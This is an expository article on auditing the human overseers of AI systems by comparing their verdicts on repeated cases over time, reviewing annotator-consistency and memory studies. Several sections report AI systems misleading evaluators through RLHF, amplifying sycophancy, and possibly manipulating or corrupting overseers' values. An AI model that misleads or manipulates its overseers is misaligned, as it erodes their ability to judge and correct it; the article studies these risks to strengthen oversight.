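# Auditing AI overseers by comparison with earlier snapshots of their judgments

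## The worry about overseers and the proposed audit

Developers of AI systems rely on people, called overseers, to judge whether the systems behave well, and use their verdicts to train, approve or correct the systems. A verdict is an overseer's label, rating or decision on one case. Overseers spend much of their working time with the output of the systems they judge. If that contact slowly changes their standards, their verdicts will change too, possibly without anyone noticing, including the overseers. One way to look for such a change is to store an overseer's verdicts on a fixed set of cases, called the audit set, then present the same cases again some months later and compare the answers. This comparison is the audit, and the stored verdicts from one date are a snapshot.

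### What overseers do, and how their errors spread

Some overseers rate outputs by reading two answers to the same request and marking the better one. Others approve actions, as when an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) pauses before a risky step to ask a person for permission. Overseers also settle disputes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an AI judge and a human reviewer label the same conversation separately. When they disagree, another reviewer reads both labels and the AI judge's reasoning, then decides.

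*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues that found 74% of 86 deployed systems rely mainly on human evaluation. It also cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defects.

Verdicts usually shape a model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect many comparisons from human raters, fit a reward model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. The reward model learns the raters' systematic errors as if they were correct judgments.

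In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected people's ability to judge a model's work, using reading questions and programming problems with known right answers. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program. On programming, RLHF raised human approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised correctness. On the reading questions, RLHF with a reward model that imitated human evaluators raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training changed only the model, moving it toward outputs the evaluators were already prone to misjudge. An overseer whose standards shift makes new errors in addition to these.

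Whether those new errors matter depends on whether they cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suppose that a rater in state *s* gives answer *y* to request *x* the score *r(x, y | s)*. The reward model then learns an average over all the states in the data:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\big]$$

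Here the left side is the probability that raters prefer *y* to *y′*, and σ is a function that turns any difference in score into a probability. If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, collecting more labels averages out the variation. But more labels won't remove the effect of a state that persists and pushes judgments the same way. The two authors were thinking of stressed annotators, and they offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements. The same algebra applies, though, to a persistent shift with any other cause, including AI influence.

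Training can also amplify a small shift in raters' judgments. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that under weak training pressure β, the average level of a behavior *g* changes by roughly β · Cov(*g*, *r*), where *r* is the learned reward and the covariance is taken over the model before training. So if raters come to favor answers that agree with the user, and the reward model learns that preference, training makes agreement more common.

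*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how overseer and system might get worse together. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. If developers count these quick approvals as successes, training favors confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which people then check even less carefully. This is a position paper, and the full loop is a prediction. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds the concern that overseers lose skill. For example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any may lose the sense of when an omission is strategic.

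### Wei Dai's two problems

In the 2018 post "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety," Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, argued that AI systems could corrupt people's values, by accident or on purpose. This worry is more basic than fatigue or lost skill, which don't change a person's values.

Dai starts from the observation that machine learning models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that a deliberate search can find inputs on which they fail badly (adversarial examples). He sees no reason to think human values are more robust. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their judgments may be close to random.

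An AI system that sincerely tries to help people could push them out of that range. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or invent pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist, as games and social media already do to a lesser degree. A system that tries to find out what people like most is in effect searching for inputs on which their values misfire. It might even produce, at their own request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai grants that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expects AI to make them worse by advancing the technology faster than anyone learns to handle it.

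The deliberate version can arise whenever several AI systems have different owners, since each owner gains by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thinks attack is easier than defense because an attacker can check whether the target now holds the intended value, so a system can learn which methods work. A defender must tell manipulation from useful information, and it's unclear how to do that. Cutting off outside contact would keep the manipulation out, but it would seriously hinder the person's own moral development.

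One reply is that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when an argument seems wrong. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning check each other, but he worries that both can err in the same direction, and that a safeguard good enough against other people may not hold against much stronger optimization. His post contains no data, so how much this happens is an empirical question. Researchers have begun to look for such effects in real conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes "value judgment distortion" among the patterns to flag, for instance when the AI gives confident moral verdicts instead of helping users work out their own.

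The worry is most serious where AI-assisted people judge increasingly hard questions. Many plans for supervising advanced AI give the human judge an AI assistant, train a stronger system on the resulting verdicts, and let that system assist with the next round. If the standard slips in an early round, the slip carries over into all the later ones. The answers also get harder to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research consists of what it calls "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An answer key can expose a bad judge of arithmetic, but there is no key for whether a safety argument is sound, so the judge's earlier verdicts are among the few things left to compare with.

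### The steps of the audit

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on a system's output. This is hard for someone whose own standards may have shifted. The audit provides an external record of the overseer's earlier judgments for comparison.

1. The auditor chooses the cases before the overseer starts working with the AI system, and stores each one whole: the request, the output and the instructions in force.
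2. The overseer judges every case with no AI advice on display and writes down a reason. The auditor files verdict and reason with the date, the overseer's identity and a note of which AI systems the overseer has used so far.
3. The overseer does ordinary work for some months.
4. The auditor slips the same cases, unannounced, into the ordinary work, again with no AI advice on display.
5. The auditor counts the flips, meaning the cases on which the later verdict differs from the earlier one, and counts them separately for each direction.
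6. The auditor investigates: what do the flipped cases have in common, what reasons did the overseer give each time, and what happened in between?

Several similar procedures already exist. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people write down their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record. They also propose tracking whether an overseer disagrees with the agent less and less often. But the disagreement rate may fall because the agent has improved. Repeating a fixed case rules out that explanation, because the output being judged is the same both times. Any change in the judgment must then come from the judge, the circumstances of judging or the world.

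Most existing data would fail at step 2. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that RLHF datasets don't reliably identify the rater and usually lack any history of what the rater had seen before. Nobody can reconstruct this information afterwards.

### A small example

Suppose the audit set contains 100 answers from an AI system. In January an overseer accepts 40 and rejects 60. In July the same overseer judges all 100 again.

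| | Accepts in July | Rejects in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in January | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| Rejected in January | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

Fourteen answers went from reject to accept and eleven from accept to reject, for a total of 25 flips, a quarter of the set. The acceptance rate rose only from 40% to 43%, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. This net change of 3 percentage points is the directional shift.

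Some of the 25 flips are surely noise, meaning that they go both ways and reflect no lasting change in the judge. The overseer may have been in a hurry in January, or the answer may have been borderline. People flip on repeated cases even when no one has influenced them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that people often have no settled view on value-laden questions and put one together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In that case the overseer had no standard in January to depart from. Twenty-five coin tosses easily split 14 to 11, so this table alone gives little reason to suspect more than noise. A set of 100 cases may also be too small to show a real shift of 3 points.

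Drift is a systematic change in verdicts over time, whatever its cause and whether good or bad. A shift in the same direction in audit after audit would be good evidence of drift. But there can also be substantial drift when the net change is small. Suppose the 14 newly accepted answers are all long and confident, and the 11 newly rejected ones are all short and hesitant. The overseer has then shifted greatly in favor of a style, even though the net change is only 3 points. An auditor should therefore count the changes in each direction within each kind of case, as well as over the whole set.

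If the drift is real, it could be either corruption or learning. Corruption is drift produced by influence that doesn't work by giving the judge good reasons or true information. For example, the overseer may have spent six months with an assistant that writes smoothly, and come to mistake smoothness for accuracy. Learning is drift produced by better information, skill or reasoning. For example, all 14 answers may recommend a programming technique that the overseer thought unsafe until March, when it read a careful test showing that the technique is safe. The table would be exactly the same in either case.

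### What survives of a past judge

Developers can much more easily find out how an AI model has changed, because they can keep the old one. RLHF commonly involves doing so. In the setup that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training penalizes the new model for straying too far from a fixed earlier model. Developers can run that earlier model on any request, including one that nobody had thought of when they made it.

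They can't put it to the January overseer. That person survives only as 100 verdicts and whatever reasons went with them.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that compares its AI judge every week with the majority label of at least three human raters. If the team has to replace the judge's rubric (the written scoring instructions), it keeps the previous one so it can roll back the change, but it can't roll back the raters. The weekly comparison can also miss changes that affect both the raters and the judge. When the team revises its guidelines, both change together, so they can keep agreeing even as their verdicts shift. Only a comparison with earlier verdicts would show this shift.

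To preserve an AI overseer, a developer has to freeze the model and its instructions, not just keep the same product name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that AI judges drift when the underlying model, the reading of the rubric or the mix of cases changes. A developer could also train a model to imitate the January overseer and run that on the July case. A reward model is roughly such an imitation of many raters at once. But on unfamiliar cases the imitation's answers are extrapolations, and nobody can ask the January overseer whether they're right.

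The audit depends heavily on the choice of cases, because the auditor can never get a January verdict on a question left out in January. The set should therefore go beyond the overseer's current work to include the harder questions it will face a year on. It should also include cases where influence would plausibly show. The weekly reviews in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge* turned up some natural candidates, borderline explanations that pass or fail depending on how confidently they are worded, whatever the quality of the recommendation. Clear-cut cases will rarely flip and so reveal little, but the auditor needs many borderline ones because those also flip at random. Including some cases with independently checkable answers would help in judging whether a flip was an improvement.

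Even in a well-chosen set, the January verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since the overseer may have been ignorant or prejudiced then. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that AI systems which hold people to their historical preferences could anchor them to values that are going out of date. An auditor who reset every July verdict to its January value would make the same mistake, and would discard what the overseer had learned along with any corruption. It remains an open question whether an auditor can use the two sets of verdicts, and whatever else can be collected around them, to tell corruption from learning, or can establish only that the verdicts changed.

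## Studies that gave the same people the same cases twice

Three recent studies carried out the central steps of such an audit, with a few weeks between the two rounds, although none tested for corruption. Their results give a first idea of how much verdicts change in that time and how hard it is to explain the changes afterwards.

### Crowdworkers who changed a quarter of their answers

Researchers who build labeled datasets for language software routinely report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. They rarely report intra-annotator agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label on two occasions. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that measured intra-annotator agreement. Most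 of the papers that gave a reason for repeating items cited quality checking. None considered that a person's inconsistency might be valid or informative.

For their own experiment, they recruited crowdworkers in the United States, all native English speakers with a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform. The workers labeled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, deciding whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything. Two weeks later they labeled all the texts again. Thirty people began the first task, and 16 finished both rounds of all four.

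| Task | Same person, two occasions | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference of expressions | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

So the imaginary overseer who flipped 25 of 100 answers between January and July behaved much like a real annotator. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of the labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so the flips didn't come from just a few careless people. An earlier study of hate speech labels, on the same platform and over a similar interval, found a rate of 74.5%. On a task with two labels, someone who tossed a coin each time would match half of the earlier answers, so 74% is less consistent than it sounds.

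Abercrombie and colleagues chose the 50 texts for each task because the original annotators had disagreed about them, so a flip rate of 26% is a reasonable guess for borderline cases and probably too high for ordinary ones. An auditor should still expect a similar rate, because an audit set needs plenty of borderline cases. Dropout may have lowered the rate, since 14 of the 30 people who started left the study and those who stayed may have been more conscientious. Abercrombie and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the flips may be due to inattention.

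### The agreement matrix and its "value changes" cell

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that the two kinds of agreement, taken together, could indicate why labels vary. Their matrix has four cells, shown here with the share of the 200 texts in each.

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Each is consistent over time** | Subjective question, varied views (14.5%) | Straightforward question (40.0%) |
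| **Each is inconsistent over time** | Ambiguous or difficult question, or poor labeling (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or value changes (9.0%) |

An auditor would care most about the bottom right cell, where people contradict their own earlier answers but still agree with each other. This can happen if everyone's judgments change in the same direction. The paper's examples are #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, after which a whole population might judge the same remark differently than before. The judgments of overseers who all work with one AI system could also shift together.

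Some algebra shows how far they would have to move. Take a task with two labels, and suppose each annotator independently picks "offensive" with probability *p*₁ in the first round and *p*₂ in the second. Two annotators in round *t* agree with probability *p*ₜ² + (1 − *p*ₜ)². One annotator agrees with his or her own earlier label with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Averaging the agreement between annotators over the two rounds and subtracting gives

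$$\text{inter-annotator agreement}-\text{intra-annotator agreement}=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

If nobody's standard moves, intra-annotator and inter-annotator agreement are equal. If the whole group moves by 10 percentage points, a large shift in practice, they differ by only one point, and a 30-point move opens a gap of only nine. Real annotators also have lasting differences of opinion, which raise intra-annotator agreement and can hide the gap entirely. In the experiment, intra-annotator agreement was the higher of the two on every task. An auditor looking for a shared shift does much better to compare *p*₁ with *p*₂ directly, because that comparison shows the full 10 points.

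The 9% of texts in the "value changes" cell are unlikely to reflect changed values. With 16 annotators, one text's intra-annotator agreement rests on 16 pairs of labels, and chance can move that figure by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so some texts will land in the cell by luck. Abercrombie and colleagues also expected values to shift only over periods longer than two weeks.

They report that their attempt to validate the matrix failed. Two postdoctoral researchers read the texts and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, each person would have labeled the subjective texts consistently but differently from other people, and the ambiguous texts would have drawn inconsistent labels both within and between people. But the two researchers agreed little on the marks. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,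 ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. Even after they settled their differences with a third author, the marks didn't predict how well people agreed with themselves or with each other (P = 0.26). The team had also expected offensiveness and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks, but they weren't.

The experiment can't show whether the matrix is wrong or the experts' marks were too unreliable to test it. It also couldn't test the cell that matters most for an audit, because "the annotators' values changed" wasn't one of the marks the experts could give.

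### Annotators who seemed to improve

Unlike the crowdworkers, who had no assigned work between the two rounds, the annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) had a great deal, which makes their situation more like that of overseers. They also judged AI output, specifically 1,021 dialogues (with some human editing) in which someone tries to influence an adolescent.

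The 25 annotators included ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen non-experts (adolescents, parents and teachers). For each dialogue, they marked which of 20 influence techniques it contained and wrote down the intentions behind the influence, the target's reactions and the possible consequences. Everyone first labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. Five annotators, one from each of the five groups, shared each set of 30, so there were 150 repeated dialogues in total. After the first 30, the organizers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, and they avoided using any of the dialogues as examples.

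The annotators kept on average only 65% of their labels for a given technique when they labeled the same cases again, although the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. They kept about three quarters of their labels for techniques with clear behavioral signs, such as "Door-in-the-face" (asking for something outrageous so that the real request looks modest), but only 40.8% for "Liking". They often replaced "Liking" with "Labeling", whose total rose by 46.4%.

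Experts and non-experts also changed in opposite directions, which the flat total doesn't show. Experts went from 2.06 techniques per dialogue to 2.29, and non-experts from 2.68 to 2.51. That is roughly 70 more labels from the experts and 75 fewer from the non-experts, a net loss of five. So an auditor needs to split the count by type of judge as well as by kind of case, and should choose the splits before looking at the data because so many are possible.

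Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators became more competent, especially the experts. Experts listed more intentions, reactions and consequences the second time (consequences rose from 2.28 to 3.27 per dialogue), while non-experts barely changed. In all groups, the later answers tended to be more detailed and take a broader view. A language model classified these changes without being told which answer came first, and experts verified its work. Annotators also became faster, taking 5.86 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.56, and rated themselves more competent and confident.

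Much of this has other possible explanations. A longer list of consequences is an improvement only if the added ones are real. Working faster shows skill only if quality held up, and the study had no correct answers to check quality against. In interviews, annotators described reinterpreting irony as manipulation and looking for hidden intent in remarks they had once thought neutral. They may have learned to spot disguised manipulation, or they may have spent a month primed to find it everywhere. (A later section discusses the problems with annotators' own accounts of such changes.) On a workload questionnaire, the same people rated their performance lower than before. The paper interprets this too as a sign of learning, on the theory that learners become aware of their mistakes. But if both rising confidence and falling self-assessment count as learning, it's hard to see which answers would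 have been evidence against it.

Agreement between annotators is better evidence, because skilled judges of the same thing should converge, though people can also converge on a shared mistake. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where again 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among non-experts. Across all 25 annotators it rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which wasn't statistically significant.

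### What the model training tested

Markiewicz and colleagues produced the most objective-looking evidence by training language models to detect the techniques, once with the early labels for the 150 dialogues and once with the late ones, and comparing the results. They scored each model by Jaccard similarity, the number of techniques in both the model's list and the annotators' list divided by the number in either.

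When the team counted only techniques that at least three of the five annotators had marked, the late labels gave better results in every comparison, by small margins. The gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 0.0011 with three labeled dialogues in the prompt, 0.0088 with ten, and 0.0149 with thirty (from 0.5214 to 0.5363). Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that the team fine-tuned on the labels, gained 0.0069. When the team accepted techniques that two annotators had marked, the differences were too small to matter.

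Better labels should produce better models, but the higher score of the models trained on the late labels may not support the competence reading, because of how the team tested them. The team scored the models against labels that the same 25 people had given in the main stage, after the calibration session. The early labels date from before that session, and the late labels from after the whole main stage. Suppose the annotators had all picked up a bad habit in the first days of the main stage, such as marking every compliment as flattery. The habit would affect both the test labels and the late labels, but not the early ones. A model trained on the late labels would then score higher because it had learned the mistake.

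The gain is evidence that the late labels resemble the main-stage labels more than the early labels do. That is evidence of modest drift, since noise alone wouldn't favor the late labels, but it doesn't show whether the drift was an improvement. To learn that, the team would have needed test labels from someone outside the process, or some dialogues in which the writer had deliberately used known techniques. The paper says that without gold standard labels, an increase or decrease can't count as desirable until qualitative evidence confirms it, and it suggests adding non-subjective tasks in future work.

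The paper also notes that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence, which is a caution against using intra-annotator agreement as a target. In this study, the experts were more consistent over time than the non-experts and also showed more signs of improvement. Evidently, people can learn while changing few of their labels, provided the changes correct earlier mistakes.

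### Scientists rating one idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked for ratings on a scale instead of labels. Their 63 participants were active researchers in six departments at Duke University. Each participant took two surveys, a median of 23 days apart, and rated seven research ideas in each. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, the control idea, came from a real paper close to the participant's field and was the same in both surveys. The researchers put all the ideas into one format, shuffled their order and did not tell participants that one would be repeated. Participants scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and also rated it on eight dimensions such as originality and clarity.

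The control idea's average score rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, P = 0.121), so the rise could easily be chance. Individual ratings changed far more. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that persists from one occasion to the next, was 0.586. It would be 1 if everyone had repeated their earlier score.

From this unreliability one can work out the minimal detectable change, which is the smallest change in one person's rating that an auditor could confidently distinguish from noise. The calculation starts from the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical random error in a single rating, which Zhang and colleagues put at 1.585 points. A change is the difference between two ratings that each contain such an error, so its random part is larger by a factor of √2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that noise alone stays within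 95% of the time:

$$\text{MDC}_{95}=1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times 1.585\approx 4.39$$

A scientist who gave an idea 5 in the first survey and 9 in the second would still be within that range. On a scale like this, the audit can therefore detect almost nothing from one overseer and one repeated case. It becomes informative only when results are averaged over many people, as here, or over many cases for the same person. A later section covers how many are needed.

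### A result that depended on six people

An earlier version of the paper's abstract reported a much firmer finding, a rise of 0.61 points among 57 participants (P = 0.005). The current version keeps all 63 participants and shows how the result varies with the rule for removing outliers.

| People removed | Participants | Rise in control idea | P | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.44 | 0.121 | 0.586 |
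| 1 | 62 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.671 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.036 | 0.718 |
| 4 | 59 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.738 |

The rise is positive under every exclusion rule but significant at the 5% level under only one. Removing a single person lowers it from 0.44 to 0.31, which implies that this person's change was about nine points on a ten-point scale. The participant may have really changed their mind or may have misread the scale. None of the published variants reproduces the sample of 57 or the rise of 0.61. According to the supplement, the sample of 57 came from dropping anyone whose change lay more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the group, but in the table of variants the same rule removes only one person.

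Screening of this kind is standard in survey research, where an extreme inconsistency usually means that someone wasn't paying attention. It's a bad idea in an audit for changed standards, because it excludes people based on the quantity the audit measures. If one overseer in sixty has been badly corrupted, that overseer is the outlier the screening would remove. Removing the largest changes also makes everyone else look steadier, which is why the intraclass correlation rises from 0.586 to 0.738 down the table. An auditor who suspects carelessness can screen for other signs of it, such as implausibly fast answers, and should set the rule before seeing the second round.

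The data don't prove the drift in the paper's title, at least as a change in the average score, but they do show a lot of noise. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the weight of each of the eight dimensions in the overall score had changed. They found no significant difference between the surveys and concluded that the scientists' priorities had stayed the same. This kind of test could be useful for overseers, because someone who has come to mistake polish for accuracy might give more weight to polish but still give the same average score as before. However, finding no significant change among 63 people over about three weeks isn't strong evidence that the weights are stable.

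### Using the repeated idea as a correction

The researchers also used the control idea to correct the measured progress of an AI system. The system had generated 100 candidate ideas for each participant. For the first survey, an AI evaluator picked the best six using weights that the researchers had set by hand. They then tuned the evaluator to the ratings from that survey and had it pick six from the same 100 for the second survey. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher on average, which most studies would report as an improvement without correcting it.

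But if the participants had simply become more generous, the same rise would appear without any improvement in the ideas. The control idea hadn't changed, so its rise gives an estimate of the added generosity. The correction subtracts it, person by person:

$$(\text{AI}_2-\text{AI}_1)-(\text{control}_2-\text{control}_1)=0.29-0.44=-0.15$$

The results for all 63 participants don't show whether tuning helped, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift. The corrected change has a P value of 0.611, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.5. That interval includes both zero and the full raw gain of 0.29. In the earlier figures, the raw gain was 0.28 and the control idea rose by 0.61, so the corrected change was −0.333. Its interval, from −0.861 to 0.194, excluded the raw gain.

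Subtracting the change in the control idea's rating removes a possible bias but adds most of the uncertainty in the result. For each person, that change has a random error of about 2.2 points. If ratings of AI ideas are about as noisy, averaging the changes in six of them leaves an error of about 0.9. More control ideas would have reduced the uncertainty, but the researchers included only one because they feared that a longer survey would discourage participants.

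The method also assumes that whatever changed in the judges affected their ratings of the AI ideas and the human idea equally. The paper notes that this could fail if participants found the human idea better by contrast after reading a dozen AI ideas. The control idea's rating would then rise even though nobody had become more generous toward AI ideas, and subtracting that rise would hide a real improvement. An audit of overseers usually faces the opposite risk. Overseers who have grown used to an assistant's style might become more lenient toward that style alone. Their ratings of a human-written control case would then stay the same, and the method would not correct for the leniency. A control case should resemble the cases it is used to correct, so an audit should use old outputs of the same AI system.

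Because both selections came from the same 100 candidates, an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas happened to appear in both surveys. This gives about 175 further repeated ratings of the kind of idea whose scores the correction adjusts. Comparing how these ratings changed with how ratings of the human idea changed would directly test the assumption. The overlap also weakens the main comparison, because tuning can't have improved the ideas it left in place.

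As another sign of drift, Zhang and colleagues report that the tuned evaluator matched human scores less well in the second survey than in the first. Drift would produce such a decline, but so would overfitting, because the researchers had tuned the evaluator on ratings from the first survey. The second survey also contained only ideas that the tuned evaluator ranked near the top, which left its scores little room to vary. That narrow range tends to lower the correlation even if the human judges haven't changed.

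### What happened between the two occasions

In all three studies, anything that happened to the judges between the two rounds could have changed their verdicts. The Polish annotators attended a calibration session, practised for a month, repeatedly used a glossary of techniques, and read nearly two hundred AI-written dialogues. The Duke scientists learned how the survey worked, rated a batch of AI ideas, and kept reading in their fields. Zhang and colleagues tested the ratings of the control idea and found no significant effect of the order of the ideas, the quality of earlier ideas, the time of day, the length of the gap, or faculty rank.

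The crowdworkers' 26% can't serve as a general background rate of flipping, with anything above it attributed to the intervening work. Choosing between two or three labels is a different task from picking any number of 20 techniques, so the 26% can't be compared with the 35% of technique labels that didn't survive. A usable background rate has to come from the same judges on the same cases. The simplest way to get one is to take two snapshots a few weeks apart before the work with the AI system begins, which none of the three studies did.

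None of these studies had a comparison group either. Markiewicz and colleagues could have asked another 25 people, chosen at random from the same pool, to attend the calibration session and label the 30 dialogues on the same two dates without doing the main work in between. If both groups had changed equally, that would have ruled out practice on the other 175 dialogues as the explanation. The equivalent for overseers is a group that does similar reviewing over the same months without contact with the AI system. An employer may find that expensive, and it becomes impossible once everyone uses the system. A difference between the groups would show that the contact changed people's verdicts, but not whether it did so by teaching them something.

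## Hiding the repeated cases from the judge

A repeated case can reveal a change in an overseer's standards only if the overseer judges it afresh the second time. An overseer who remembers the January verdict may repeat it, and the audit then misses a real change. An overseer who realizes that a case belongs to an audit may judge it more carefully than other cases. The July verdicts would then show how the overseer judges under inspection, while most of the verdicts that train the AI system come from cases judged less carefully.

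### What judges remember

Radiologists often compare two imaging techniques by having the same people read the same patients' scans twice. Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, describe several ways that memory of the first reading can distort the second. A reader may recognize a scan and match the earlier answer. Haygood, a radiologist, once found two nodules on a chest X-ray, remembered that there had been three, and kept looking until she found the third. Readers may also try so hard not to copy their earlier answers that they reject correct ones, or they may confuse one scan with another and repeat the answer they gave for the other scan.

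Readers may not be aware that this is happening. Haygood and Evans describe a researcher, Kallergi, who had two readers interpret whole-body scans of thyroid cancer patients. She planned a gap before they reread the scans with detailed head and neck images added, but they did the second reading within two days, while she was out of town. They insisted they hadn't remembered the scans, but Kallergi had them repeat the second reading a month later. The first two readings were similar, and the third differed significantly from both. The second and third readings used the same images, so the images can't explain the difference. Two readers are a small sample, but the episode is a reason not to rely on judges' reports that they don't remember.

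The effect on an audit is easy to work out. Suppose an overseer would flip a share *f* of the cases when judging them afresh, but remembers a share *m* of them and repeats those verdicts. The auditor then observes

$$f_{\text{observed}}=(1-m)\,f$$

and any directional shift shrinks by the same factor. So memory usually makes a judge look steadier. But it can also cause a false alarm. Say an auditor measures the background flip rate with two snapshots only two weeks apart, when the overseer still remembers 30% of the cases. A true flip rate of 25% appears as 17.5%. Six months later the memories have gone and the auditor observes the full 25%, an apparent rise of 7.5 percentage points in an overseer who hasn't changed at all. The background measurement should therefore use the same interval as the audit itself.

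In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016) tested how long radiologists remember X-rays. They showed 11 radiologists 72 X-rays of bones and joints for three seconds each and told them to memorize the images. The radiologists then saw 36 of these mixed with 36 new ones and marked each as old or new. Tested immediately, they got 72% right. With another set of X-rays and a delay of 27 to 68 days, they got 50%, the same as guessing. Evans and colleagues concluded that the gap between viewings needn't exceed a month and a half. However, the delay averaged about 50 days and the only other test was immediate, so seven weeks is a safer reading of the result than six.

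Overseers may remember cases for longer because they spend minutes on each one instead of seconds and, in this audit, also write down a reason. The variety of the set matters too. In an immediate test, radiologists correctly classified 85% of mixed everyday scenes, but only 67% of scenes when all of them showed forests. An audit set that ranges widely, as it should for other reasons, will be easier to remember than a hundred similar customer-service replies. However, Haygood and Evans describe a study in which four radiologists looked again at mammograms from two to three years earlier, and only one recognized a single case of his own.

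Some cases stay in memory longer than others. Haygood recognized a forearm X-ray after four years because a tumor had visibly widened the channel for the bone's blood supply. Yet she has finished a report on an unremarkable chest X-ray and, moments later, dictated a second report on the same one. *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (2011) recommends leaving out images with obvious incidental abnormalities. The equivalent for text would be leaving out cases with an odd name, a good joke or a shocking request. But an auditor can't count on spotting every memorable case. Evans and colleagues asked three chest specialists to sort chest X-rays by how easy they would be to recognize, and the sorting did not correlate significantly with what other radiologists recognized.

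### How long researchers wait

Few researchers wait seven weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues' review found 56 language-processing papers, 15 of which gave too little information to work out the interval between the first and second labels. Most of the others repeated items in the same session, and the rest used intervals from a few minutes to a year. Radiologists wait longer, but often not long enough. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) identified 68 experiments in which memory could have biased the results. The median gap was 14 days, and only seven experiments had a gap of 60 days or more. Sixteen reports didn't state whether there was a gap.

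Two of the papers in the Abercrombie review tested how the interval between repeated judgments affects their consistency. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match words between a text and its translation, then repeat the work after one week, two weeks or a month, and found that consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found a similar decline in the consistency of ratings over intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Fading memory would produce this pattern, but so would standards that change more over longer intervals, and neither study distinguishes between the two explanations.

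Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own experiment partly because of these papers. The papers support that choice only weakly, since one stopped after a few days and the other found that consistency was still falling after two weeks. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) supports it better. That study repeated hate speech items after two to eight weeks and found no further decline beyond two weeks, though it had only 22 annotators.

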